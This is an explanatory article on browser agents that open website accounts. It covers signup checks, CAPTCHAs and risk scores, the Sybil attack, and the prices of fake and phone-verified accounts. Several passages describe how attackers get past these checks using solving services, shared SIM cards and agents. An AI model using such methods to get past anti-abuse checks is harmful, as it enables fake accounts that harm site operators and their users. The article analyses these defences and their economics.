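# AI agents that open accounts, and what they mean for login requirements

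## How websites check new accounts

An online account is a personal space on a website that its holder enters with an identifier, such as an email address, and a password. Many websites have a login requirement, which limits some content or functions to visitors who are signed in. To get an account, a visitor fills in a signup form and goes through whatever checks the site's operator has set up. Operators designed those checks with people and scripts in mind. Scripts are conventional automation that follows fixed instructions. A browser agent is a newer kind of visitor, a language model that operates a web browser, reading pages and choosing clicks and text to reach a goal. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) dates the arrival of such agents to 2023. Browser agents can fill in signup forms and pass some of the checks.

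### Why sites require accounts

Online shops have the best-documented reasons for requiring accounts, because European regulators have been asking whether those reasons are good enough. The European Data Protection Board's *Recommendations 2/2025* (2025), a consultation draft, lists the usual ones: carrying out a sale, running a subscription, keeping some offers for members, and managing orders. An account also lets a shop remember what a customer bought and tailor its pages to that history. The board grants that shops may have a commercial interest in compulsory registration, and the draft examines whether that interest makes the requirement lawful. As Peterka Partners' *New requirements on mandatory account creation in e-commerce* explains, the draft leaves out social media, search engines and online news sites, where other reasons matter more.

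A site that wants to limit each person to one vote, one free trial or fifty messages a day has to count people, and without accounts it can count only browsers and network addresses. In November 1999, the website Slashdot ran a poll on the best graduate school in computer science and recorded voters' network addresses to stop anyone voting twice. Students at Carnegie Mellon wrote a program that voted thousands of times anyway, and students at MIT responded with their own. MIT finished with 21,156 votes and Carnegie Mellon with 21,032, while no other school reached 1,000. *CAPTCHA*, the 2003 paper by von Ahn, Blum and colleagues that set out the theory of automated tests for telling people from programs, describes the poll. Requiring accounts would not have been enough to stop this, since the students could have written programs to register voters too. Bots were already signing up for thousands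 of addresses a minute from free email providers.

Accounts also let a website operator ban users by suspending their accounts. The harder it is to open another account, the more effective the suspension is.

Login requirements also help website operators control copying. Operators can post a file called robots.txt that lists the pages automated visitors should stay away from, but compliance is voluntary, and Fayolle and colleagues cite studies in which browser agents often ignored the file. If a site requires a login, the operator can see which pages each account is reading and slow that account down or shut it off.

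### A signup from the site's side

The sign-up form is the first check on a new account. Researchers who study websites have to open many accounts, so their method sections are a decent record of what these forms require. For *An Analysis of the Security, Usability, and Automation Capabilities of Password Update* (2025), the team prepared a name, birthdate, postal address, phone number, email address and stock answers to security questions beforehand. Some sites required confirmation by text message as well as an email address. The team dropped sites that required a passport upload or a signed contract, and it lost others when the operator banned the new account, for instance because the account did not belong to a unique or real person.

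A name typed into a form proves nothing, so site operators add checks. Automated checks usually run while the visitor is on the form. The check may be a CAPTCHA, a challenge meant to be easy for people and hard for software, or a risk score, which uses browser, network and behaviour signals to estimate how likely the visitor is to be automated or abusive. *Broken Gates* (2026) reports that the widgets that carry these checks cluster on pages with signup, login, password reset or contact forms. The study covered the landing pages of 350,174 popular sites. Many sites have no form on that page, so its counts are a lower bound. Its data also could not show whether a site acts on a check's result, so the presence of a widget is only weak evidence that the site turns anyone away.

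The operator then sends a link or code to the email address or phone number on the form, and the visitor has to open the link or enter the code before the account becomes usable. This shows that whoever is signing up can read that inbox or receive texts at that number, but not who they are or whether they have other accounts. *Personhood Credentials* (2025) describes phone numbers and email addresses as the most popular identifiers for verifying users, and adds that anyone who obtains several can create duplicate accounts without effort.

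A minority of sites also ask for an identity document. These demands can also stop honest people. In *Unveiling Usability Challenges in Web Privacy Controls* (2025), researchers registering by hand sometimes could not finish because they lacked a local phone number or a government-issued ID.

Websites keep checking accounts after they open. Dark Reading's *LinkedIn Details Features of Fight Against Fakes* (2019) reports that LinkedIn acted on more than 21 million fake accounts in the first half of 2019 and stopped 95% of them during account creation. User reports and automated detection caught the remaining million or so after signup. These figures count only the fakes LinkedIn caught, not the ones it missed. A Facebook estimate gives a better idea of how many remain. *Friend or Faux* (2020) reports that fake accounts that had passed the classifiers at registration and gone on to form connections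 made up roughly 5% of monthly active users in 2019. Both companies' figures predate browser agents, so scripts and human labour were enough to get that many fake accounts through signup.

New accounts are hard to monitor because the standard way to find fakes in a social network is to look for accounts with few ties to real users, and any new account has few ties. *Friend or Faux* therefore uses early signs, including how real users respond to the account and how often they reject it. In 2021, Xu, Li and colleagues described another Facebook system, a machine-learning classifier for abusive accounts that had already got past the company's other defences.

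An operator who becomes suspicious of an existing account can also repeat a signup check, perhaps months later. *Predictive Response Optimization* (2025) describes a social-network abuse system that can respond with CAPTCHAs, phone or email verification, or other enforcement actions.

### From puzzles to background scores

The search engine AltaVista built the first practical test for telling people from bots, to keep bots from automatically registering web pages with it. The test showed slightly distorted characters that the text-recognition software of the day misread. Yahoo's email signup later used a test by von Ahn and colleagues that asked visitors to read a distorted word.

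The 2003 paper defined a CAPTCHA as a program that generates and grades tests which most people can pass and current programs cannot. The formal definition has two conditions. The first is that at least a given share of people must succeed with better than a given probability, which can only be established by testing people (the paper notes that colour-blind users, for example, may do badly on some tests). The second is that any program that succeeds too often must be usable to solve a problem that AI researchers agree is hard and unsolved. This approach was modelled on cryptography, where a cipher is safe as long as nobody can factor certain large numbers. Von Ahn and colleagues called it a win-win because either the test holds and sites can tell people from programs, or a program beats it and AI has advanced, though only the first outcome helps site operators.

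That definition refers only to current programs, so a test can stop meeting it as programs improve. Von Ahn and colleagues wrote that many AI researchers expected every hard AI problem to be solved eventually, and they proposed switching to a new problem whenever an old one was solved. They also showed that repeating a test can widen a small gap between people and programs. If the best program passes one time in ten, requiring two passes in a row cuts its success to one in a hundred. Accepting visitors who pass most of a longer series also lowers the program's success rate, without shutting out people who slip once. But the number of rounds needed grows roughly with 1/(β − η)², where β is the success rate of people and η that of the best program. By that formula, the series becomes 64 times as long when the gap shrinks from 80 percentage points to 10, and people will give up long before the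 gap closes.

Google's reCAPTCHA, one of the most widely deployed services, illustrates the industry's move from visible tests to background scoring. According to SecurityWeek, the first version made every user type out distorted text. The second used other data about visitors and let many of them through after they ticked a box. The third requires no action from the user. Google's *reCAPTCHA v3* documentation says the service monitors interactions in the background and gives each request a score from 0.0 for a very likely bot to 1.0 for a very likely good interaction. The site's operator decides how to use the score. Google suggests a starting threshold of 0.5 and recommends quiet responses, such as asking for email verification when a login scores low, over outright blocking. Google Cloud's *Interpret assessments for websites* lists reason codes that may accompany a score, including codes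 for unusually heavy traffic and behaviour that matches an automated agent. Turnstile, from the web-infrastructure company Cloudflare, similarly runs a series of small tests in the visitor's browser, including computational puzzles that the machine solves without the user's help.

These products are still called CAPTCHAs, but a background score does not fit the 2003 paper's definition. That definition required the test's code to be public and ruled out any reliance on a secret, whereas Fayolle and colleagues class both reCAPTCHA v3 and Turnstile as proprietary. The score also does not rely on a hard AI problem. It measures how closely a visitor's browser, connection and pattern of movement resemble those of ordinary visitors, so greater intelligence alone does not let a model defeat it. The score can misjudge people with unusual browsers, and a finding of "automated" does not show whether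 the automation is harmful.

In April, *Introducing Google Cloud Fraud Defense, the next evolution of reCAPTCHA* (Zhen, 2026) announced that reCAPTCHA would become part of a larger product in which operators can allow or block visitors by risk score, type of automation and the identity of the agent. The product would check most users silently, from registration through to checkout. After years of removing puzzles, Google has also added a new challenge for suspicious activity, in which a person scans a QR code with a phone. Google labels this challenge an experimental preview and offers visual and audio challenges to users who cannot complete it.

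### Account creation and other automated abuse

Signup abuse is easily confused with other things bots do to accounts. The usual terms come from *Automated Threats to Web Applications*, published by OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security. It names 21 threats, nearly all of which involve misusing functions that work as designed. For example, someone can open ten thousand accounts through a signup form that has no bugs. Six of the 21 threats relate to accounts and the checks around them.

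| OWASP threat | What the automation does | Accounts involved |
|---|---|---|
| Account Creation | Opens multiple accounts for later misuse | New |
| Credential Stuffing | Tries stolen username and password pairs in bulk | Other people's |
| Credential Cracking | Guesses usernames or passwords | Other people's |
| Scraping | Collects content or data for use elsewhere | None, fake or compromised |
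| CAPTCHA Defeat | Solves anti-automation tests | Any or none |
| Account Aggregation | Gathers several accounts in one intermediary application and acts for their holders | Existing |

OWASP's *OAT-019 Account Creation* distinguishes account creation, which makes new accounts, from credential stuffing and credential cracking, which target existing ones. The two kinds of attack need different defences. A second factor at login, such as a code sent to the owner's phone, protects an existing user whose password has leaked, but it doesn't stop the use of a newly opened fake account, because the person who opened the account chose the phone.

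OWASP's *OAT-008 Credential Stuffing* lists "account takeover" as another name for credential stuffing. The term is more useful as the name of a result, gaining control of someone else's account, because an attacker can also do that by guessing a password or tricking the owner into revealing it. Scraping often requires no account, but OWASP's *OAT-011 Scraping* notes that some scrapers use fake or compromised ones. In those cases, signup abuse or account takeover is the first stage of the scraping.

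OWASP defines account creation as opening several accounts for later misuse. A browser agent that opens one account for a person who asked for it meets neither part of that definition, though its visit may look much the same to the site. The closest entry in OWASP's list is probably account aggregation, in which software acts for account holders, but those accounts already exist. Zaw (2026), one of the project's leaders, reported that version 1.3 of the handbook, released in March 2026, still has the same 21 threats, and that the project is studying traffic from AI agents as it works towards version 2.0.

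### What a browser agent is

A browser agent consists of a model, software that clicks and types, and a browser. The model receives the page as text, an image or both, and chooses an action. The control software carries it out, then the model receives the updated page and chooses again. Fayolle and colleagues report that most agents pair a language model with the browser-control frameworks that scripts already used. Early agents read only text, while newer ones interpret the page visually and some can operate a whole desktop. The browser may run in a company's data centre or on the user's own computer.

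Each signup check tests something different about an agent. A CAPTCHA tests the agent's model. A risk score mostly examines the browser, the connection and how the agent clicks. A confirmation code tests only whether the agent has access to an inbox or a phone.

A script can use the same framework and browser as an agent, but it has no component that reads the page. Its author specifies in advance which field takes the email address and which button comes next, so when the site's designer moves the button, the script fails until the author repairs it. An agent follows an instruction in ordinary language and can adapt to a form it has never seen. Fayolle and colleagues designed their test sites to require this ability. Each agent had to find and submit a three-field form on a live page whose menu links kept changing order. The sites also used various defences, and some agents got past all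 of them.

Scripts cope badly with unfamiliar forms. The crawler in *Unveiling Usability Challenges in Web Privacy Controls* found a signup form on 4,070 sites but managed to register on only 828 (20.3%), despite what the researchers call rigorous engineering. Some sites required a local phone number or an ID, which stopped the human testers too, so the failure rate overstates what an agent would gain by reading forms better. The figure also describes one program facing thousands of different sites. Someone who wants ten thousand accounts on a single site can write and maintain a script for that one form, and has little need for a model that reasons about every click. An agent's flexibility matters more when there are many sites and few accounts on each, as when a person asks for an account on a site the agent has never visited. Even then, the agent may not have a phone number to give if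 the site requires one.

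## What an account is supposed to prove

An account proves very little by itself. When a visitor logs in, the site learns that they have the password, phone or security key attached to the account. The *Glossary* in the digital identity guidelines from NIST, the US standards agency, defines authentication as proof that a claimant possesses and controls such things. The site can then treat today's visitor as the one who came last week, but it cannot tell whether that visitor is a person or how many other accounts they hold. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out that automated programs can use valid credentials too.

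Login requirements usually assume much more than this. GitHub is a site where programmers store and share code. Under its terms of service, in force since 27 April 2026, a human must create the account, and nobody may have more than one free account. The account serves as the user's identity on GitHub and represents their authorisation to use the service, and its owner is responsible for everything that happens under it. Yet the only personal detail the terms require for a free account is a valid email address, and a real name is optional.

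### Five claims

The claim that *a human is present* means that a person, not software, is carrying out the action at that moment. CAPTCHAs and risk scores test for this, but emailed codes do not. The claim also goes out of date quickly, so a CAPTCHA solved at signup is no evidence of who will operate the account next month. Lee and Elmore, in *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet*, describe sessions on Cloudflare's network that shift from human to agent and back, as when a shopper browses a store and then leaves the checkout to an assistant.

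The claim that the holder is *one distinct person* means that a real person holds the account and has no others on the site, or no more than its rules allow. Human presence does not establish this, because someone who solves a CAPTCHA every ten seconds could open 2,880 accounts in an eight-hour day. Email and phone checks are weak evidence, as the same person can hold several addresses and numbers. *Personhood Credentials* adds that hardware keys are not scarce enough either, and Ford (2020), in *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy*, rejects network addresses and credit card numbers because people can buy more of them. Ford also separates being a distinct person from being an identified one. A site could in principle know that each voter is a different person without knowing any of their names, and personhood credentials aim to make that possible.

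*The holder's identity is known* when the site can connect the account to a particular real-world person or organisation. NIST calls the check for this identity proofing. The service collects information about an applicant, validates it and verifies that it belongs to them, often using an official document. Even a genuine document does not show that a human is present, since an agent could upload its owner's passport scan. It shows distinctness only if the site compares it with the documents it already has. Many services do not need to identify their users, and NIST advises that they can use anonymous or pseudonymous accounts.

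*The holder has permission* when whoever is using the account is entitled to do what they are doing. The site's operator may have to agree, and so may the account's owner if someone else is acting for them. Signup checks can't detect permission; they collect facts that the operator uses to decide whom to admit. A ticked box records that a person or a program accepted the terms. If the owner allows something that the site's operator forbids, the consequences are a legal question.

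The last claim, that *someone can be held to account*, means that if the account does harm, a person or organisation will face a consequence they cannot easily escape. To sue, the site needs to know who the holder is, but suspension can work on an anonymous holder too. Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) describes a trade-off in which a system can have only two of three properties: decentralisation, anonymity and accountability. The web is decentralised and anonymous by default, so a blocked client can open a new account with its reputation intact. Logging in through a third party adds accountability but reveals the user's activity to that party.

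### Four cases

These claims can come apart, as four kinds of account holder show.

| Who holds the account | Human present | One distinct person | Identity known | Permission | Someone accountable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person whose assistant registered for them | Not at signup | Yes, if they have no other account | Only if the site checks | The owner's, perhaps not the site's | The owner, if the site can trace them |
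| A person with two pseudonymous accounts | Yes | No | No | Depends on the site's limit | Partly, through suspension |
| An openly declared AI | No | No | Its operator's, perhaps | Only where sites admit AIs | Only if a person or company answers for it |
| An operator with a thousand accounts | Sometimes | No | Rarely | Rarely | Hardly |

An account opened by the assistant clearly doesn't show that a human is present, but that alone does most sites little harm. Cloudflare sees no meaningful difference between an assistant that books concert tickets and a person who would have booked them by hand. GitHub's terms nevertheless ban accounts registered by automated methods, even when the owner asked for the account. *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web* (Parvez, 2026) reports that some sites block agents deliberately, while others mistake them for scrapers.

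*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that organisations should refuse unregistered agents, as they refuse unverified customers, because accepting one means dealing with "a counterparty about whom it knows nothing". This argument is reasonable for a bank, which has to know its customers anyway, but less convincing for a discussion forum that admits anyone with an email address. If an agent gives its owner's email address, the forum's operators know as much about that owner as about their other members.

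A person with two pseudonymous accounts passes any test for being human. Whether the accounts harm the site depends on how the person uses them, and the signups could look identical either way. Someone might use one account for professional discussions and the other to ask about an illness, which hurts nobody. Voting with both in a poll would make the count wrong.

It is hard to say what "one" means for a declared AI. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) explains that proofs of human uniqueness rely on bodies or social ties, while an agent's capabilities can be duplicated at almost no cost. *AI Identity* (2026) likewise observes that human authentication ultimately depends on a single embodied identity that persists and resists cloning, and that agents have no such identity. A site that wanted to give each AI one vote would first have to decide which copies count as the same AI.

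*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) distinguishes "thin" identification, which ties each action of an AI to a responsible human, from "thick" identification, which tells the AIs themselves apart as lasting units with coherent goals. GitHub requires only the thin kind, and its login requirement works even when the everyday user is software. Its terms allow "machine accounts" for automated tasks, provided that a human sets up the account, supplies an email address and takes responsibility for what it does. Each person may have one free machine account besides their own.

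*SoulAuth* (2026) argues that an AI's identity should not depend on a human's account if the AI persists over time, authenticates itself and changes its credentials. An independent identity would help a site recognise the same AI after an update, but it would not give the site anyone to recover damages from. Arbel and colleagues want law to act on AIs directly because agents increasingly make decisions that no human reviews. They propose a kind of corporation that AIs would run and identifiable humans would own, with assets a court could take. Until something like that exists, a site that wants accountability needs a human or a company behind the account.

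An operator with a thousand accounts most undermines what an account is supposed to prove. At least 999 of the accounts do not represent another person, and suspending one leaves the rest working. But a human may well have been present at every signup, because the operator can pay people to fill in the forms. Even a perfect bot detector would let those workers sign up and block a harmless AI assistant.

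A site therefore can't tell whether a visitor is harmful just by knowing whether it is a bot or a human. Cloudflare writes that there are "wanted bots" and "unwanted humans", and suggests that operators ask instead whether traffic is an attack or whether someone is gaming their advertisements. The labels are also easy to fake. *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that software trying stolen passwords made 414,210 visits to one marketplace disguised as AI agent traffic, while a real agent presented itself as a desktop browser.

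### Why distinctness is hard to guarantee

The claim about distinct people has a limit that computer scientists have known about since 2002. John Douceur of Microsoft Research was studying peer-to-peer networks, in which computers store and process data for one another. These networks keep copies on several machines in case one is hostile, but the copies offer no protection if those machines are secretly one. In his paper *The Sybil Attack*, Douceur asked whether a computer that knows others only through their messages can tell that two identities belong to different parties. Posing as many participants to gain influence or resources is now called a Sybil attack.

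Douceur's model favors the defender in several ways. Every message arrives, nobody can jam the network, cryptography stops one party from forging another's identity, and attackers have limited computing power. But the model leaves out a trusted authority to vouch that each party has only one identity. It also leaves out direct physical links between machines, since such a link would show that a distinct machine was at the other end.

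Without an authority, two parties can directly prove that they are two only by doing something that one party could not do alone. For example, a computer might give every identity a puzzle that takes a lot of computation to solve by a deadline. The puzzle has to be easy enough for the weakest honest participant, so by Douceur's first lemma, an attacker with ρ times that participant's resources can pass as ρ participants (rounded down). Douceur's second lemma is that if the tests do not all happen at the same time, the attacker can present any number of identities, because it can pass one test and then use the same machine for the next. Tests of storage space partly solve this problem, since the challenger can keep asking to see pieces of the stored data, but the test data would then take up most of each participant's disk.

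The network could instead admit any newcomer that q existing members vouch for. The third lemma shows that a group of q attackers can then admit as many false identities as it likes, and so can a smaller group with enough resources to fake the missing members. The fourth shows that if honest members test newcomers at different times, one attacker with minimal resources can present a different identity to each batch of q members. With 100 honest members and a q of 5, the attacker gets 20 identities.

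A network could therefore do without an authority only if participants had nearly equal resources, everyone tested every identity at the same time, and the required number of vouchers exceeded the number of failures in the whole system. Douceur concluded that large systems cannot realistically meet these conditions.

Unlike a peer-to-peer network, a website has an operator who decides whom to admit, but the operator still can't tell who is behind a form. Open signup also fails to meet the timing condition, because people register at all hours. Suppose a puzzle takes the slowest visitor's phone one minute, and an attacker has a thousand times that phone's computing power. The attacker can open 1,000 accounts a minute, or 1.44 million a day. A harder puzzle slows the attacker but doesn't limit the total number of accounts.

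Most operators respond by relying on an outside authority. A phone check depends on the companies that issue numbers, and a document check depends on a government. Douceur found the same kind of dependence in a storage system that identified machines by their network addresses. He warned that apparently unrelated changes to a mechanism the system relies on, such as a proposed privacy feature for internet addresses, can undermine its security. A phone check would weaken in the same way if numbers became easier to get, even if the site changed nothing.

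An authority that issues identities must still ensure that each party gets only one, and *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that Douceur gives no method for doing so. In practice, someone has to do this manually or in person, which is expensive for a large system, and the authority must also find and cancel lost or stolen identities. Ford proposes simultaneous public gatherings at which each attendee receives one anonymous token. This comes close to meeting Douceur's conditions, with bodies in place of computers, because each person has only one body and can't attend two gatherings at once.

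Douceur's result rules out a guarantee that each account belongs to a different person, but it doesn't address how much extra accounts cost to create. A site may still be able to make them expensive enough that few people bother. The proof applies equally whether the attacker uses scripts, hired workers or language models. Open signup could not provide that guarantee even before browser agents existed, but agents might change the cost of exploiting that weakness.

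### The argument that login requirements are finished

The claim "agents can pass signup checks, so login requirements are finished" skips several steps. A complete version would need at least four premises:

1. Browser agents can reliably pass the checks that real sites use.
2. Agents make unwanted accounts substantially cheaper or more numerous than scripts and paid workers already did.
3. A login requirement is useful only if its signup checks keep software out.
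4. Operators have no acceptable replacement for the checks that fail.

The first premise needs evidence for each kind of check. In 2024, *Personhood Credentials* called CAPTCHAs inadequate against sophisticated AI, which supports the premise for CAPTCHAs but doesn't cover phone or document checks. Tests on working sites and records of real signups are needed to establish how far the premise holds.

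The second question is whether agents make accounts cheaper to get at scale. An agent could pass every check and still change little if the same accounts were already cheap to get by other means. Answering this requires knowing the price of a whole account, including the inbox and phone number, as well as the cost of running the model.

The third premise is false as stated because it assumes that accounts serve only to establish human presence, and GitHub's machine accounts are a counterexample. A narrower version is more plausible, since easy automated signups could ruin polls, free trials and usage limits. Measurements are needed to show how much an operator can still protect by limiting or suspending accounts after signup.

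The fourth premise depends on how well the alternatives work and whom they exclude. Operators could ask for identity documents or personhood credentials, or require agents to show who runs them. An alternative might stop mass registration but still be unacceptable because too many honest people cannot use it.

Cloudflare starts from the same worry and predicts nearly the opposite outcome. If current defences against bots stop working, it expects more sites to require an account before showing any content, or to tie access to a stable identifier. Cloudflare sells bot detection, so it has a commercial interest in this warning. Operators could also add login requirements, as it predicts, and find that they don't work. If agents can open accounts easily, requiring an email address and a password will not keep many of them out, and operators will probably want the stable identifier as well.

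## What it costs to open an account

In *Quantifying resistance to the Sybil attack*, Margolin and Levine (2008) worked out a critical value for each system and attacker goal. A Sybil attack is worthwhile only if the value of the goal divided by the cost of identities exceeds this critical value. They found that for many applications a successful attack may be expensive, even though nobody can rule it out.

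### When mass registration pays

A simpler version of this test works for people who open accounts in bulk to make money. Let c be the cost of an account, s the chance that it survives long enough to be useful, and v what it earns if it does. Mass registration pays when

s × v > c

In an invented case, an account costs $0.20 to open, half of the accounts survive, and each survivor earns $1. The average account brings in $0.50, for a profit of $0.30. If the operator limits what new accounts can do so that a survivor earns only $0.30, the average account brings in $0.15 and loses $0.05, even though the operator has not blocked any signups. If survivors still earned $1, the operator could make the accounts unprofitable by catching more than 80% of them or by raising the cost of opening one above $0.50. Raising the cost is the hardest option on honest newcomers, who have to get through the same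 signup.

The inequality barely applies to people who aren't after money, such as someone trying to sway an election, who may be willing to lose five cents an account. When the money arrives also matters. Okta, which sells login software, investigated fake signups in late 2025 that made money from the verification texts themselves. In this fraud, called SMS pumping, a site pays to send each text and the fraudster takes a share of the fee. Limits on new accounts don't reduce that income, because the fraudster gets it before the account is usable.

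How often an attacker has to pay also matters. Suppose an account costs $0.20 to open and earns $0.05 a week. It breaks even after four weeks, and over a year the opening cost averages less than half a cent a week. If the site triples the opening cost to $0.60, the account breaks even after twelve weeks and still makes a profit from then on. But a recurring cost of $0.06 a week makes the account lose money every week. Margolin and Levine proposed a recurring charge for this reason. A weekly fee would drive ordinary users away from most free sites, but sites can impose a similar cost on attackers by suspending fake accounts quickly. If these accounts last two weeks on average, each earns about $0.10 before the attacker has to spend another $0.20 to replace it.

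### What accounts sell for

Researchers first estimated the cost of opening an account by buying fake accounts. With Twitter's permission, a team bought 121,027 fake Twitter accounts from 27 merchants between June 2012 and April 2013. The typical price was $40 per thousand, or four cents each, according to an article published by Canada's federal police, the RCMP.

Phone verification made accounts more expensive. *Dialing Back Phone Verified Account Abuse* (Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues) puts the price of phone-verified accounts at 10 to 100 times that of others. *Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts* (Iatskiv, Grier and McCoy, 2014), from the same project, examined 4,695 purchased Google accounts and a random sample of 300,000 more, and found that sellers relied heavily on free internet phone numbers. Market prices fell by 30–40% while those numbers were in wide use, and recovered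 after Google penalised signups from the providers that sellers abused most. The cost of getting past Google's check therefore depended on how easily outside providers gave out numbers, which is the kind of dependence Douceur had warned about.

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Demystifying the Underground Ecosystem of Account Registration Bots*, collected 100 automated registration tools and found that the tools relied on outside services for phone numbers, CAPTCHA answers and network addresses. They estimated that, for each registration, the phone number cost between $0.015 and $0.15, the CAPTCHA answer between $0.0015 and $0.30, and the network address less than a third of a cent. Together, these come to between about $0.017 and $0.45 per registration if every service works at the first attempt, which was not always the case in the team's trials on five large sites.

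The study's estimate for the whole trade, $4.8 million to $128.1 million a year, is shakier. The study multiplies the cost of a registration by 310,000 new phone numbers a day and by 2.5 accounts per number, an average from a sample of 100 numbers. Gao and colleagues call the result conservative because they could not cover every supplier, but their count of phone numbers looks too high. At 310,000 a day, suppliers would have added 9.6 million numbers during the 31-day survey, but the team saw only 8.6 million different numbers in total. The daily figure probably counts some numbers several times because more than one supplier listed them.

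Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the online manipulation economy*, built the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index to track a narrower price, that of a single text-message verification. The index has recorded this price daily since July 2024 for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries. The buyer gets one code, sent to one phone number, so the price doesn't include the inbox, the network address or the software that fills in the form. According to the index's *Methodology*, the researchers identified 17 sellers, ranked them by web traffic, and chose from the top ten those that had open price and stock data and sold verifications of comparable quality. The averages give more weight to sellers with more stock.

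The price of opening an account varies widely by country. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) gives average prices for the year to July 2025 of $4.93 in Japan, $3.24 in Australia, $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $0.08 in Russia. It attributes the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to photo ID rules. Global averages by platform range from $0.08 for Meta, Grindr and Shopify to $1.02 for WhatsApp, with Telegram at $0.89.

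These are asking prices, and a code doesn't always work. When the researchers tried to verify US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large supplier and over 90% with another. Much of the gap came from the difference between virtual numbers, which many platforms block, and physical SIM cards. If buyers also pay for failed attempts, the US average of $0.26 per code works out to about $1.24 per working account at the lower success rate and $0.29 at the higher one.

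An attacker can also register accounts in whichever country is cheapest, unless other users can see where an account comes from. Telegram and WhatsApp accounts are tied to visible phone numbers. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, verification prices rose by an average of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp. The researchers found no link between elections and prices for Facebook or Instagram, where an account registered in Russia can post about American elections without most readers noticing its origin. Expensive SIM cards in Japan therefore probably do little to protect a Japanese discussion on Facebook.

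### Several accounts on one phone number

One phone number can often serve several accounts, and then the price of a number overstates the cost of an account. Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026), in *Identity Amortization*, work out by how much. Suppose a number costs K and supports m accounts, and each account has further costs of a, such as an email address. An attacker who fills every number pays K/m + a per account, while an operator who assumes a fresh number each time will estimate K + a. The estimate is too high by a factor of

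(K + a) / (K/m + a)

which can be as large as m if the other costs are negligible.

Maleki and colleagues applied a version of this to prices from the 2014 Google study. A single-use code cost $0.14, a SIM card cost between $0.14 and $0.42, and the CAPTCHA and email address together added $0.0057 per account. They assumed five accounts per SIM card, because 58% of the abusive accounts in the Google data were on phone numbers with at least five accounts. Sixty accounts would cost $8.74 with a separate code each, but $2.02 or $5.38 with shared SIM cards, depending on the price of the card. The estimate based on separate codes is therefore 4.3 or 1.6 times too high. The cheapest phone-verified Google accounts sold for $0.085, less than the $0.1457 it would have cost to open one with its own code, so sellers must have been sharing numbers or using a cheaper method.

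The same model shows how countermeasures affect an attacker who opens 60 accounts with the more expensive SIM cards and switches to whatever is cheapest after each change.

| Change | Extra cost to the attacker (60 accounts) | Extra cost to an honest person (one account) |
|---|---|---|
| Each account costs $0.01 more | $0.60 | $0.01 |
| Each single-use code costs $0.01 more | $0 | $0.01 |
| Each SIM card costs $0.01 more | $0.12 | $0 |
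| At most four accounts per number | $1.26 | $0 |
| At most three accounts per number | $3.36 | $0 |

In the model, raising the price of codes hurts only the honest person, because the attacker doesn't buy them. In practice, most honest people use the phone they already have instead of buying a code. A limit of three accounts per number eliminates the attacker's saving. It would also inconvenience a family that shares a phone, which the model doesn't take into account. Google's *Verify your account* confirms that the company limits how many accounts each number can create, but Google does not publish the limit.

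The prices in this exercise are more than ten years old. When Maleki and colleagues substituted the Cambridge index's current code prices for the United States and the United Kingdom, the estimate was still between 1.2 and 4.3 times too high, though they had to keep the old SIM prices. Their model also covers only one service at a time. Anton Dek, who leads the Cambridge index, says one SIM card can be used for hundreds of platforms, and that sellers recover its cost on verifications for popular apps before profiting from the rest. A small site that limits each number to one account can therefore still be cheap to attack, because sellers have already recovered the cost of the SIM card from verifications on other sites.

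### Agents or scripts

Opening an account also takes the labour of filling in a form, and language models could change this part of the cost most directly. In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) argue that the price of human labour has kept attackers away from small targets. Attacking an application with 10,000 users is cheaper than attacking one with 10 million, but it isn't a thousand times cheaper, so the big target pays better. A model that adapts to each target automatically removes much of that labour. An attacker whose attempts fail 10% of the time loses only about 10% of the value. Carlini and colleagues were writing about software exploits, but the same reasoning applies to a small forum whose signup form nobody would have paid a programmer to automate. They acknowledged that some of their attacks were still too expensive to run widely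 in 2025, but expected falling model prices to change that.

An experiment on scraping partly supports this. *Beyond BeautifulSoup* (Bhardwaj, Diwan and Wang, 2026) compared scripts written by a language model with agents that did the whole job, on 35 sites and with the skills of a novice user. On simple pages, the scripts finished in under two seconds, while the agents took 10 to 20. Only the agents could handle logins, and the better of the two agents succeeded on 63% of sites with simple logins and 70% of those that also emailed a code. But the researchers had opened the accounts beforehand, so the agents never had to register. They also left out the browser-control frameworks that serious script writers use, because they thought beginners would struggle to set them up. The results are better evidence of what a novice can now do than of what an experienced bulk registrar would choose.

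Castle's *While anti-bot vendors talk about AI agents* argues instead that attackers who want thousands of fake accounts will keep writing scripts to create them, rather than send a general-purpose agent through the signup form for each one. On this view, AI is more useful for understanding a site's defences and repairing the scripts when the site changes. Castle sells bot detection, and the article is partly a complaint about competitors. Its evidence is what the author has seen in online communities of bot developers, and it gives no counts.

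In *Building Browser Agents* (2025), an agent took 205 seconds and $0.1454 of model use to compare prices and go through a checkout, which is a longer job than most signups. That is more than the price of a British phone verification and slightly over half the price of an American one. At that rate, ten thousand accounts would cost $1,454 and take 569 hours of browser time, though an attacker could run many browsers at once. In *Agentic Compilation*, Chundru (2026) calculated that an agent repeating a five-step task 500 times would cost about $150, or $15 if it reused most of its earlier work. If a model planned the task once and ordinary software repeated the plan, model use for all 500 runs would cost under $0.10. Chundru, who works for the company Selfotix, derived these costs from assumed page sizes. In a small test on forms, the model produced a usable plan in eight cases out of ten.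 Model prices have kept falling, so all these figures are probably too high, but a script that never calls a model will still be cheaper to repeat than an agent that does.

The choice between a script and an agent then depends on how many accounts the attacker wants on each site. Suppose a programmer charges $150 to automate one signup form, and an agent costs $0.15 per account. Ignoring the small cost of running the script, the script is cheaper beyond 1,000 accounts. If AI cuts the cost of writing it to $15, the script is cheaper beyond 100. Even then, an agent is cheaper for someone who wants twenty accounts on each of 500 sites. Carlini and colleagues can therefore be right that small sites are losing the protection they had because attacking them wasn't worth the trouble, even if most of the software that opens accounts is the kind Castle describes.

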